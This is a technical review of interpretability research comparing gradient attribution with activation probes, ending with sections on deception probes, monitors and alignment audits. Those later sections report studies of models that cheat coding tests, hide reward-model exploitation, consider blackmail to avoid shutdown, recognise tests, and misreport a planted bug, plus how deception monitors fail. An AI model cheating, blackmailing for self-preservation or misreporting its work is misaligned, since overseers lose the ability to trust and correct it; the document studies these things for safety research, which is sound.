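The gradient nearly always gave the right sign, but its correlation with the true effects was only moderate on the Gemma models. How researchers combine prompts also matters. For 17% to 52% of features, the covariance between the edit and the gradient was larger than the product of their averages. Researchers should therefore multiply the gradient by the edit on each prompt before averaging. On GPT-2, using the average gradient of similar prompts instead raised the error from 0.026 to 0.054.

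Guo and colleagues also steered along 380 feature directions chosen for their large probe slopes. With very small steps, the median effect matched the attribution to within about 0.1%, while the probe's slope was typically 130 to 400 times too large. But these steps changed the probability of the answer by less than 0.1%, so the close match mainly confirms that the researchers calculated the gradient correctly.

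The attribution was less accurate for larger steps. When the added amount equalled the feature's maximum activation, the attribution had the right sign for at least 93% of features in every model, but it was off by more than half for up to 24%. At five times the maximum, it was off by more than half for 65% to 74% of the features selected by FDFI and 39% to 60% of those selected for their large probe slopes. Even at that distance, this first-order estimate was closer to the measured effect than the probe's slope was for at least 95% of features.

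Attribution and a probe can select different features. For "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing FDFI's top-ranked feature raised this probability only to 0.353, while removing its 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403. The gradient closely predicted both changes. Guo and colleagues chose this example afterwards, using a rule that required attribution to do better than FDFI, so it illustrates the difference but is not independent evidence for it.

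A broader comparison used each method to choose up to ten features, then removed each method's features together on new prompts. In all 28 combinations of model and task, the features chosen by attribution had a larger effect than those chosen by correlation, a rank test or the probe's slope. They also had a larger effect than the FDFI features in 23 of the 28, but the confidence interval for the average difference included zero. Attribution directly targets features with large effects on the answer, so it has an advantage in this test that may not carry over to other purposes.

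### Changing gradients without changing behaviour

The argument about unobserved directions also counts against gradients. If the data do not determine how a network responds in those directions, someone can change its gradients there without changing its answers. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, illustrate this with a bank that decides on loans by the formula

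score = 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income

The gradient shows that the decision depends mostly on gender. The bank then adds taxes as an input, which are always 40% of income, and changes the formula:

new score = 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income + 1000 × (0.4 × income − taxes)

The term in brackets is zero for every real applicant, so every decision stays the same. But the gradient is now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1000 for taxes, which makes the decision look purely financial. This gradient is correct, since raising income by 1 without changing taxes would raise the score by about 400, but no two real applicants differ in that way.

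Anders and colleagues prove that this is possible for any classifier whose data vary in far fewer directions than there are inputs. They also trained image classifiers whose gradient maps showed the number 42 for every picture. Accuracy changed by only about 0.2%, and the same altered network gave misleading results with plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) reports a similar result for text, using a second network to direct the gradients towards the first word or very common words. These were deliberate manipulations, so they do not show that ordinary training produces such misleading gradients.

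A simpler change, adding the same function of the input to all the logits, leaves the probabilities unchanged on every possible input, because they depend only on differences between logits. But it can change the gradient of a single logit arbitrarily, as *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out. The added function cancels in logit differences and in the log-probabilities that Guo and colleagues used, so the gradients of both stay the same.

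Anders and colleagues propose removing the part of the gradient that points in directions in which the data never vary. For the bank, this gives about 0.90 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for taxes with either formula, so the discrimination is visible again. With images, they first have to estimate the directions in which the data vary, and this took about 48 hours on four GPUs for one dataset.

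Projecting the gradient onto the directions in which the data vary helps to explain decisions on ordinary inputs, but it can make predictions of interventions worse. Suppose H = (X, X) and the output is the second coordinate. The full gradient is (0, 1), which correctly predicts that changing only the first coordinate doesn't affect the output. The projected gradient is (0.5, 0.5), which wrongly predicts that increasing the first coordinate by 1 raises the output by 0.5. Steering edits often point in directions that the data hardly cover, and projection removes the gradient's component in those directions.

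### Different internals with the same behaviour

In *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, Srinivas extends the objection from gradients to features. Training adjusts a network to produce the right outputs, but many different internals can produce the same outputs. For example, multiplying a layer's activations by an invertible matrix and building the inverse into the next layer would leave the network's function unchanged, but each coordinate would mix information from several of the old ones. A more complicated invertible transformation could make the activations unreadable to a linear probe without changing any output.

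An invertible linear transformation of the activations preserves some measurements. A refitted linear probe can be as accurate as before. An edit translated into the new coordinates has the same attribution, because the gradient changes in a way that offsets the change in the activations. The scores of single neurons are not preserved, because the new coordinates are different quantities.

Steering has a similar ambiguity. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) notes that if J is the Jacobian from the activation to the logits and Jv₀ = 0, then adding v₀ to a steering vector does not change the output to first order. A steering vector can therefore work without being the direction the model itself uses. The proof treats the later layers as linear and requires that some directions have no effect on the output.

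Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments on two models are weaker evidence. They added random directions at right angles to steering vectors for traits such as politeness, and the trait scores usually changed by less than 0.2 standard deviations. But a random direction among thousands would rarely affect one particular trait, so this doesn't show that those directions have no effect on the output.

The multiplicity argument rules out inferring a network's internals from its behaviour alone, but not measuring them directly. Srinivas suggests training networks to be smoother so that their gradients are less arbitrary, and looking for similar constraints that would make features easier to interpret. For gradients, the constraint would have to limit steepness rather than curvature, because the bank's added term is linear.

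## Experiments that rank the same features both ways

Several teams have scored the same features with both gradient-based and activation-based methods, then removed or amplified the top-ranked features to see which ranking was better. Their results seem to conflict. In one study, features chosen by gradient affected the model's answers no more than features chosen from a probe's weights, but in others the gradient clearly did better. Much of the conflict comes from whether the score included how active each feature was and which output the researchers took the gradient of.

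### Features behind a truth probe

*Decodability is Not Causality* studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model, on factual statements about subjects such as cities and inventors. The prompt told the model to answer deceptively, and the model replied "True" or "False". The researchers first reproduced a known linear probe for truth. At layer 20, the probe scored a true statement higher than a false one 98% of the time.

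They then took a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features for the same layer and ranked the features in two ways. If w is the probe's weight vector, dᵢ the direction of feature i and fᵢ its coefficient, the two scores are:

probe alignment = |w · dᵢ|

gradient sensitivity = average of |∂M/∂fᵢ| over the statements

M is the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False". The two lists shared 2 of their top 16 features, 12 of their top 100 and 22 of their top 200. Two random lists would share 0.02, 0.6 and 2.4 features on average, so the overlap is far above chance but only about 12%.

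To compare the rankings, the researchers removed sets of 16 features from the residual stream and counted how many answers switched.

| Features removed | Answers that switched | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by probe alignment and activation together | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Highest probe alignment | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest gradient sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.055 |
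| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the entire probe direction switched 18.1% of answers, so the best set of 16 features had nearly the same effect.

Surprisingly, the 16 features that ranked high on both lists switched about twice as many answers as the top 16 from either list, even though the researchers had to go more than 100 places down each list to find them. The size of the change to the activation doesn't explain this, because removing the shared features took away only 5.7% of the activation's length, compared with 13.9% for the features with the highest probe alignment.

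The advantage was smaller when the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, removing 28 shared features switched 12.2% of answers, while removing 28 features that ranked high only on the probe's list switched 8.5%.

In a run on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". These counts exaggerate the asymmetry because the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements. About 12% of the "True" answers switched, compared with 4% of the "False" ones. The ablation also did not make the model more honest, as its accuracy under an instruction to deceive fell from 40% to 33%. The researchers think the shared features represent truth, so removing them takes away evidence for "True". But the features might instead represent a general tendency to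 answer "True", which would produce the same pattern.

These results come from one model, one layer and one dictionary. The researchers tried to repeat the analysis on a probe that detects code written to cheat visible tests, but the dictionary's reconstruction preserved only 26% of that probe's score. Removing features changed about a third of the probe's predictions when it ran on the reconstruction, but almost none when it ran on the real activations. This kind of comparison therefore requires a dictionary that captures what the probe detects.

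### Rankings that ignore whether a feature is active

Neither of the two rankings includes the feature's coefficient, so either one can favour features that are inactive on nearly every statement.

Probe alignment is the size of the gradient of the probe's score with respect to fᵢ. The dictionary represents the activation as a sum of the terms fᵢdᵢ, so the probe's score is approximately the sum of fᵢ(w · dᵢ), and it rises by w · dᵢ when fᵢ rises by 1. Gradient sensitivity is the size of the gradient of the model's answer. The study therefore compared the gradients of two different outputs, although it presents the comparison as one between a probe and a gradient.

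The method that selected the most effective set does use the coefficients. The researchers gave each feature a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusted the weights until the weighted sum of the terms fᵢ(w · dᵢ) matched the probe's score, with a penalty that kept most weights low. Each term is gradient times activation, with the probe's score as the output. The researchers then removed the 16 features with the highest weights. This switched nearly three times as many answers as removing the 16 features with the highest probe alignment, and the two sets shared only 3 features.

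The fair comparison would be with a set of features ranked by gradient times activation for the True/False answer itself. The study didn't include one, so it doesn't show that probes find influential features better than gradients do. When Guo and colleagues made a comparison of that kind, attribution did better than the probe.

Using the absolute value also puts the gradient ranking at a disadvantage, because it places features that favour "True" next to features that favour "False". Removing both kinds together can cancel their effects. When the researchers removed increasing numbers of the shared features, the proportion of switched answers rose to 31% with 96 features removed, then fell to 10% with all 126 removed, because the lowest-ranked features pushed the answer the other way.

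It is less clear why the shared features did so well. The researchers suggest that a feature high on both lists must be active and aligned with the probe. But a feature's gradient sensitivity correlated with its average activation at only 0.07, so ranking high on the gradient list is very weak evidence that a feature is active.

Including activation in the score can greatly change how features rank. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) ranked dictionary features in a vision model by sensitivity alone and by a score that combines sensitivity with activation. One feature ranked 146th by sensitivity but 2nd by the combined score, because its average activation was very high. The top feature by the combined score ranked 3rd by sensitivity, so the two methods can also rank a feature similarly.

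### Features behind misaligned answers

Dupre la Tour and Mossing use an attribution score that includes the activation and keeps the sign, so their experiments are a better test of what gradients can do.

They began with a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and that had become misaligned more broadly. They collected 35 pairs of the model's answers, each with one misaligned and one acceptable answer to the same prompt. They kept the 100 features whose attributions differed most between the misaligned and the acceptable answers. For comparison, they chose the 100 features whose activations differed most between this model and a separate, aligned one.

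They then steered with each feature, suppressing it in the misaligned model or adding it to the aligned one, and had GPT-5 grade the answers. More of the features chosen by attribution changed the rate of misaligned answers, and the average change was larger. The same was true in a second test, which used 148 pairs of answers and a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

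Part of the difference may come from the data, since the attribution list comes from comparing answers from one model and the activation list comes from comparing two models. Training on health advice could change the activations of many features unrelated to misalignment. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect activation differences to do even worse after broader training, for a similar reason.

However, they could not simply have compared activations between the paired answers. Their score covers the tokens of the prompt, and the model processes the prompt before it writes either answer, so the activations there are identical for both. Only the gradient differs, because it depends on which answer the loss refers to. If g and g′ are the gradients for the misaligned and the acceptable answer, the difference in attribution at one token is:

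−((g − g′) · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

The activations show which features were active before the model answered, and the gradients show which of those features favoured one answer over the other. Comparing the same two answers by activations would require using the answers' own tokens, where the misaligned text is already present.

One feature had the largest difference in attribution in both cases. It also had the strongest effect of any feature on either list when added to the aligned models, raising misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable endorsements by 40%. The texts that activated it most were long political arguments. But when the researchers steered with it, the model wrote aggressive and inflammatory text, so they named it the "provocative" feature. Someone who labelled it only from the texts that activate it might have called it a politics feature and overlooked it when looking for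 causes of misalignment.

Steering shows that this feature can produce misaligned answers. It is weaker evidence that the feature produced the original ones, because steering can push a feature well above the level it reached on those prompts. Suppressing features in the misaligned model tests this more directly, and features chosen by attribution did better on that test too.

### How the target changes the explanation

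A gradient describes its target, the output the researcher differentiates. In the three-unit network, F = sigmoid(2a) + 0.5b, and unit c tracks tense without affecting F. A probe for past tense could use the score c − 1.5, which is positive when c is 3 and negative when c is 0.

| Unit | Gradient of F | Gradient of the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.0007 | 0 |
| b | 0.5 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 1 |

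With the probe's score as the target, the gradient ranks c first, just as the probe does.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) tested this choice in a real model. The paper describes a prompt in which a harassment report quotes a toxic message and the model continues with the harmless word "removed". An attribution graph for that word can show why the model chose it, but may omit the features that detected the message's toxicity.

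Palit and colleagues therefore used the same procedure to build two graphs for each prompt. The target was the logit of the next word in one graph and the score of a linear probe for a concept in the other. The nodes were features of a transcoder, a sparse dictionary that predicts an MLP block's output from its input. In each graph, they kept the features that together accounted for 80% of the effect on the target.

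They then removed the features found only in the probe's graph, those found only in the word's graph, or those found in both. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B, with 50 prompts per concept. Each cell shows the probe's score after removal and how often the most likely next word changed.

| Concept | Score before | Probe-only features removed | Word-only features removed | Shared features removed |
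|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3, 0% | 101.8, 100% | 36.5, 38% |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1, 0% | 28.7, 100% | 0.6, 30% |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4, 0% | −20.9, 92% | −11.2, 17% |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8, 25% | 41.8, 100% | 2.9, 67% |

For toxicity, removing the probe-only features cut the score by 60% and never changed the word. Removing the word-only features changed the word every time and hardly affected the score. (The reasoning probe gave negative scores on all the test prompts, so an ablation that weakens its signal moves the score up towards zero.)

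The separation is weaker for truthfulness. Removing the probe-only features lowered the score by 29% and changed the next word on a quarter of the prompts, while removing the shared features lowered the score by 93% and changed the next word on two thirds of them. So the features that produce the truthfulness score also seem to help determine the next word.

Palit and colleagues' experiment shows that each graph contains many features that matter for its own target and hardly at all for the other. They also conclude that concept encoding and generation rely on separate circuits that do not overlap causally. That conclusion is too strong, because for toxicity, reasoning and truthfulness, the shared features had a larger effect on the probe's score than the probe-only features did.

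Palit and colleagues also report no test that removes random sets of features of the same size. Their "control" row shows the model with nothing removed. The missing test matters most for the word-only features, because they removed more of them. For toxicity, they removed about 347 word-only features and about 190 probe-only ones, and for reasoning, about 539 and 130. Removing several hundred random active features might also change the next word on many prompts.

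The two sets are a partial control for each other. Removing 190 features didn't change any words, so a large ablation doesn't necessarily disrupt the output. But the researchers chose those features because they were absent from the word's graph, so a small effect on the word was likely. And because the probe reads a middle or late layer, removing any word-only features in later layers couldn't have changed its score.

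Llama-3.2-1B gave similar results for toxicity. Removing the probe-only features lowered the score from 0.43 to −0.10 and changed no words. For truthfulness, the probe was barely better than guessing, with an accuracy of 55%. Its graph had only about 11 features of its own, and removing them had no effect.

A graph with a probe's score as its target can also show what the probe has learned. In Gemma-2-2B, one of the features that best predicted the toxicity score responds to insults about a person's intelligence, which a toxicity probe should use. The most informative feature for sentiment appeared in the graphs of 87 of 100 prompts and responded almost equally to positive and negative reviews, so it seems to detect film reviews in general. One truthfulness feature responds to place names, and many false statements in the training data put a city in the wrong country. The gradients are still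 useful here, but they explain the probe's score, including its dependence on the dataset, and not the model's answer.

### Explaining a probe and testing the model

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) trained probes on SAE features from GPT-2 small to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They scored the features' contributions to the probe's output with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input, and compared these scores with the probe's own weights. They then tested the scores on GPT-2 rather than on the probe, by changing features inside the model and measuring the difference between its logits for "wonderful" and "awful".

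One of the probes had a hidden layer, so the three attribution methods could give different results. Over 116 features, the rank correlation was 0.80 between integrated gradients and gradient times input, 0.62 between integrated gradients and SHAP, and 0.42 between gradient times input and SHAP. The size of the probe's weights had a correlation of at most 0.04 with any of the three. This is unsurprising, because all three methods use the difference between a feature's activation and a baseline, and ranking by weight size doesn't. Agreement among the three is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right about GPT-2.

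The main test on all 116 features used steering, not ablation. Xie and Al-Moubayed checked whether the size of a feature's score predicted the size of its effect, and whether the sign of the score predicted the direction of the effect. The table shows rank correlations, with an asterisk on those that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
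|---|---|---|
| Linear probe: the three attribution methods (identical here) | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear probe: weights | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Probe with hidden layer: SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Probe with hidden layer: integrated gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Probe with hidden layer: gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Probe with hidden layer: size of weights | −0.01 | no sign |

Attribution was somewhat better at predicting how much a feature matters, and the linear probe's weights were better at predicting which way the feature pushes the output.

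The attributions probably failed on direction because of how Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged them. For a linear probe, a feature's attribution on one sentence is its weight multiplied by the difference between its activation and the baseline. They averaged this over 2,000 sentences, and the baseline was the feature's average activation over 100 other sentences from the same dataset. Both groups were random samples, so the average difference should be close to zero, and its sign depends mostly on which sentences were in each group. Multiplying the weight by a number with an arbitrary sign removes the weight's information about direction.

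The correlation with effect size may also be partly an artefact. Features with larger activations tend to get larger attributions, and the researchers also steered these features further because they scaled the steering strength to each feature's usual activation.

Attributions for single sentences avoid the averaging problem, and they predicted direction better in an ablation test on 100 sentences. Among active features, the correlation for the linear probe was 0.14, which is still low but higher than the −0.31 for the averaged scores. These attributions are exact for a linear probe, so any error must come from the difference between what the probe uses and what GPT-2 uses to choose between "wonderful" and "awful".

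Other ablation tests gave mixed results. With 20 randomly chosen features, only one result was nominally significant, a correlation of 0.45 between the linear probe's weights and the direction of the effect. Chance alone would produce one or two such results in more than 30 tests of this kind.

A more informative test used 100 pairs of sentences in which the researchers knew what had changed the sentiment. When they added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence, the ablation effects of individual features correlated more strongly with the attribution scores (0.54 for single-sentence SHAP scores and 0.46 for the averaged attributions) than with the probe's weights (0.17).

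When they instead deleted the only sentiment word, the correlations fell to 0.25, 0.16 and −0.10. The researchers suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. A simpler explanation is that features for the deleted word may no longer be active in the edited sentence, where the ablations took place, so removing them would have no effect.

### Detecting a concept and changing the next word

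*Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) builds new directions from gradients and from activations instead of ranking existing features. It compares the results on 15 tasks in ten models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters.

They specified each concept by pairs of words that could complete the same text, such as "she" and "he" for gender. From these pairs, they built three kinds of direction:

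- The activation direction is the average difference between the activations at the two words, once each word is part of the text.
- The activation-gradient direction uses the position just before the word. It is the average difference between the gradients of the loss for predicting each word.
- The weight-gradient direction is the same difference for gradients with respect to the model's weights, and the researchers apply it by editing the weights.

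They gave each direction two scores. The detection score is the worst result on several measures of how well the direction separates the concept from neutral text and from rival concepts. The intervention score is the average change in the probability of the intended word when they strengthen or weaken the concept. They limited the strength of each intervention so that the model's general language modelling score fell by no more than 1%.

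On average, activation directions were the best detectors, while gradients were better for interventions. Activation gradients changed the probability about twice as much as activation differences did, even though both methods steer by adding a vector to the residual stream. Weight gradients did best overall. The table shows results for four of the tasks on Mistral-7B, with a logistic probe and the best single SAE feature included for comparison. Each cell gives the detection score out of 100, followed by the change in probability in percentage points.

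| Source of the direction | Name task | Country of a city | Gender | Language of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 100 / 0.6 | 100 / 20.1 | 100 / 37.6 | 91 / 0.4 |
| Activation gradients | 99 / 40.6 | 95 / 33.3 | 100 / 25.4 | 52 / 0.5 |
| Weight gradients | 100 / 42.3 | 98 / 16.0 | 100 / 24.9 | 59 / 1.2 |
| Logistic probe | 100 / 2.1 | 100 / 43.0 | 100 / 23.6 | 99 / 0.0 |
| Best SAE feature | 100 / 1.0 | 83 / 10.5 | 97 / 29.7 | 92 / 0.3 |

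In the name task, which fits the average pattern very well, all five directions detected the concept almost perfectly, but only the two computed from gradients had much effect on the answer. The other tasks differed. For gender, the activation direction had the largest effect, and for countries the logistic probe did. For language, none of the directions changed the next word much, however well they detected the concept.

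The choice of target helps explain why gradients did better on interventions. Drechsel and Herbold took the gradient of the loss for predicting a particular word, then measured how much the probability of that word changed. The gradient's target was therefore almost the same quantity as the test, whereas they computed the activation direction without using the model's output. Xie and Al-Moubayed used a different quantity for each, taking gradients from a probe and testing on GPT-2's logits, and their correlations were low.

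The position where activations are measured also matters. Both texts in a pair are identical until "she" or "he" appears, so their activations don't differ before then. The activation direction therefore has to come from a point where the word is already in the text, but an intervention has to act before the model writes the word. A direction that indicates that the text contains "she" may not make the model write it.

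Drechsel and Herbold tested how much position matters by choosing SAE features from activations before the word. This raised the average intervention score from 5.0 to 7.5 percentage points, still far below the scores of the gradient methods. They conclude that position explains only part of the gap. This conclusion is convincing for SAE features, but the same test is impossible for activation differences, so position might matter more for them.

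The advantage of activation gradients also depends on choosing the right layer. The researchers usually used the single layer with the best detection score on validation data. When they used all layers at once, activation gradients were hardly better than activation differences for interventions, although weight gradients kept their lead. Their intervention score covers only the next word, so a direction that does well on it might not control a longer answer.

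The best detector and the best intervention came from different measurements, so Drechsel and Herbold also trained a feature that uses activations to detect a concept and weight gradients to change it. In a smaller test on five models and eight tasks, this feature generally did better on both scores than trained features that used only one kind of measurement, but it did not consistently beat the simple averages.

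## Which evidence supports claims about a model's intent

The measurement that best detects a concept is often not the one that best changes a model's output, so a single score can't show what a model intends. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that an item is in stock, although the database in its prompt lists the item as sold out. Saying that the model intended to mislead the customer makes three claims:

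- Representation: the model's activations carry the relevant fact or goal, here that the item is sold out and that the customer will believe otherwise.
- Use: this representation helps to produce the false answer.
- Generality: the same representation does this across products, wordings and incentives, and doesn't depend on one surface cue.

Suppose a model tells a customer that a sold-out item is in stock. If the model never represented the item as sold out, its answer was a mistake. If it did, but it opens nearly every reply with "Yes, we have that", the information didn't affect the answer. If it gives customers false answers only when the prompt contains the word "sale", it may have learned a reaction to that word.

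Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, distinguish evidence of what a model does, what effects this behaviour has, and why it happens. They treat claims about intent as unsupported without the third kind of evidence, because the same behaviour can come from an ambiguous instruction, role-play, a habit of finishing tasks or an internal goal. For example, some models seemed to resist shutdown, but a later investigation traced much of this to unclear instructions and incentives to complete the task.

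### Probes for deception

Much of the work on detecting deception from activations builds on a linear probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. They gave a model the same factual statements after two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learned to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. The researchers left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe couldn't simply rely on whether the statement ended truthfully.

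*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that this probe reached an AUC above 0.96 on tests that included insider trading and deliberate underperformance on evaluations. The AUC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive response higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance.

The statements are the same after both instructions, so the probe can't rely on their content. But the training examples tell the model to play a deceptive person, and the model isn't trying to deceive anyone in them. The probe might therefore learn to detect a kind of role-play.

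Gupta and colleagues tested this with false or deceptive-sounding text that the model produced for harmless reasons. They used two of the original probes for Llama-3.3-70B, one trained on the paired instructions and one on role-play scenarios. Both probes flagged 87% to 100% of responses as deceptive when the model was sarcastic, played "wrong answers only", made counterfactual statements or recited a character's lie as an actor in rehearsal. They flagged fewer than 36% when it translated or paraphrased a lie from a story, or answered as an alien visiting Earth. When it answered as a medieval peasant, the role-play probe flagged 96% of responses and the paired-instruction probe flagged 4%.

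Gupta and colleagues suggest that the probes detect role-play, false information or deception as a topic. None of these explains the whole pattern. A translated excuse is as false as a recited one, and both concern deception, but the probes flagged translations much less often. (The low rate for the alien is less informative because one of the published examples is a true statement about Russia.) The probes may instead detect a representation that the model is deliberately voicing a falsehood, which is relevant to deception but doesn't depend on whether anyone could be misled.

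### Different kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes to find out which choices affect probe performance. The pair of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance on Gemma-2-9B, while the layer, the training facts and the choice of tokens each accounted for less than 3%. They conclude that the probes capture intent rather than content. The result shows that the topic of the training facts matters little, but probes that detected a style of role-play set by the instructions would produce the same result.

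They then tested probes on ten deception datasets. The original instructions gave an average AUC of 0.689, and the best single alternative gave 0.721. The average rose to 0.797 when they used the best probe for each dataset, chosen from probes trained on specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. That figure is optimistic because they chose each probe using results from the same dataset they scored it on. However, tests on synthetic data suggest that targeted probes often do better even when researchers choose them in advance.

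A probe trained on the original instructions scored 0.984 on a game that openly called for lying. It scored only 0.374 on questions where the model was under pressure to lie about facts it knew, which means it usually rated honest responses as more deceptive than dishonest ones. A probe trained on instructions about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697 on the same questions.

Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contain information that separates honest from deceptive responses in each dataset, although some of it may be specific to that dataset. But a direction that works for one kind of deception can fail or even reverse on another.

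### Deception without an instruction

In ordinary use, people rarely tell a model to deceive them. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared instructed deception in Llama-3.1-70B with spontaneous deception, where the prompt gave the model a reason to deceive but did not tell it to. Another language model labelled the spontaneous responses as honest or deceptive.

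The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 while the model was writing its response, compared with 0.011 by chance. Probes trained on spontaneous deception were 98% accurate on instructed deception. Probes trained on instructed deception were 89% accurate on spontaneous deception, compared with 93% for probes trained on spontaneous deception. But when a probe trained on instructed deception was also used to classify the type of deception, it correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

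Whether a probe supports a claim of intent also depends on where in the text it detects deception. At the last token of the prompt, a probe for spontaneous deception was only 53% accurate, close to chance, and it became accurate only on the response. Such a probe may be detecting deceptive text as the model writes it rather than an earlier decision to deceive.

Surprisingly, directions computed at the last prompt token worked best for steering. Subtracting the instructed direction turned 97% of spontaneous fabrications into honest answers, and subtracting the spontaneous direction turned 86%. Random directions turned 35%, so some of this effect comes from any disturbance to the model. There were also few fabrications to test. The steering directions came from layers 19 to 32, while the probe results are for layer 35, so the two differ in layer as well as token position. Still, this is another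 case where the best place to detect a behaviour differs from the best place to control it.

### What a monitor needs

A probe doesn't have to identify a cause to be useful. A fever is good evidence of an infection even though it doesn't cause it, and similarly a monitor only needs to flag deceptive responses reliably. Gupta and colleagues accept this argument. They think that failed steering weakens a claim about mechanism but doesn't show that a feature is useless for detection, and that behavioural evidence can be enough to justify monitoring.

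Reliable detection is hard when deception is rare. Suppose 1 response in 1,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 95% of deceptive responses but wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 responses, it would flag 95 deceptive ones and 999 honest ones, so only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. This may be good enough to select responses for closer inspection. But the stress tests suggest that false alarms could be far more common if many conversations are sarcastic or playful.

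A monitor therefore needs a signal that generalizes, even if the model does not use that signal. Relying on an unused signal is still a practical risk. In the three-unit network, further training could remove unit c without changing the output, and a monitor that read tense from c would stop working. Researchers would have to retest such a monitor whenever the model changed.

### The lens in alignment audits

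The J-lens, which uses an averaged Jacobian to turn activations into words, doesn't need labelled examples of deception. Gurnee and colleagues used it in audits of Claude models and on two models trained to misbehave.

One of these models had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Its developers fine-tuned it on synthetic documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and then gave it safety training. Gurnee and colleagues ran 40 ordinary coding prompts and started the model's reply with the word "I". At that position, the lens showed words such as "secretly", "fake", "fraud" and "trick", even when the user had asked for a simple function and mentioned no tests. In a comparison model trained without the cheating documents, the lens showed almost none of these words.

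The words were already common after training on the synthetic documents, before the model had practised cheating on any coding task, so they may partly reflect training text about cheating. Reinforcement learning made them more frequent, and safety training made them less frequent. They also appeared where there was nothing to cheat on, so they are better evidence of a general change in the model than of a plan for a particular answer.

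The other model had learned to please the reward models used in training, which it believed had certain biases, and to hide from users that it was doing so. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its lens readouts on all three kinds of prompt, including unrelated questions such as 17 times 23. Neither word appeared in the readouts of a comparison model, and the logit lens found neither in the trained model. An auditor who knew nothing about the training would have learned where to look. But a representation that is present on every prompt can't by itself explain why the model gave one particular answer. In both cases the evidence is a readout, with no intervention to show that the words' directions affect behaviour.

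### Removing signs of test recognition

The blackmail audit went further because it included an intervention. Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned an executive was having an affair and was planning to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage", "blackmail", "survival" and "threatening". It also showed "fake" and "fictional", suggesting the model had recognised the situation as a test.

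Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions of 28 tokens related to tests and fiction and ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each.

| | Unmodified model | Test-related directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model wrote that this was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Runs with attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

A simpler explanation is that the removal only stopped the model from writing words like "fictional", and that their absence changed the rest of its written reasoning. If so, some of the unmodified runs that never mentioned a test should also have led to blackmail, but none of the roughly 52 such runs did. At the rate of 13 in 180, about four would have, and the chance of seeing none would be about 2%. This makes the simpler explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it, since those runs may have come mostly from the prompts least likely to lead to blackmail. The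 comparison was with the unmodified model, so removing unrelated word directions would also be a useful control.

The result supports the claim that the model used its recognition of the test, which helped prevent blackmail. It doesn't show the same for "leverage" or "threatening". Those words named an opportunity that the unmodified model declined in all 180 runs, and a model also has to represent blackmail to refuse it. Even after the recognition was removed, the model refused in more than 90% of runs, often on ethical grounds.

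Another experiment tested whether an effect of training depended on word directions. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when interrupted and asked for them, then tested it without interruptions. The model had to summarise the work of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had planted one instead. On a scale where 1 means presenting the planted bug as real, training lowered the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 word directions related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22, but left the model without this training at 0.25. This control shows that the removal didn't simply make any model less honest.

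In a second test, which used role-plays containing a hidden instruction to deceive, the same kind of removal raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23. It also raised the untrained model's score from 0.38 to 0.48, so part of the change did not depend on the training.

### A score for test recognition

Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to score test recognition. They averaged the lens's log-probabilities for "fictional" and "simulation" and subtracted the average for a hundred unrelated words. On transcripts from Opus 4.6, this score separated positions that natural language autoencoders had flagged as silent test recognition from other positions with an AUC of 0.853. The score rose when researchers steered the model towards treating a conversation as a test. It fell on all eleven sets of test prompts that they had rewritten to look more realistic, although the fall was statistically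 significant on only eight.

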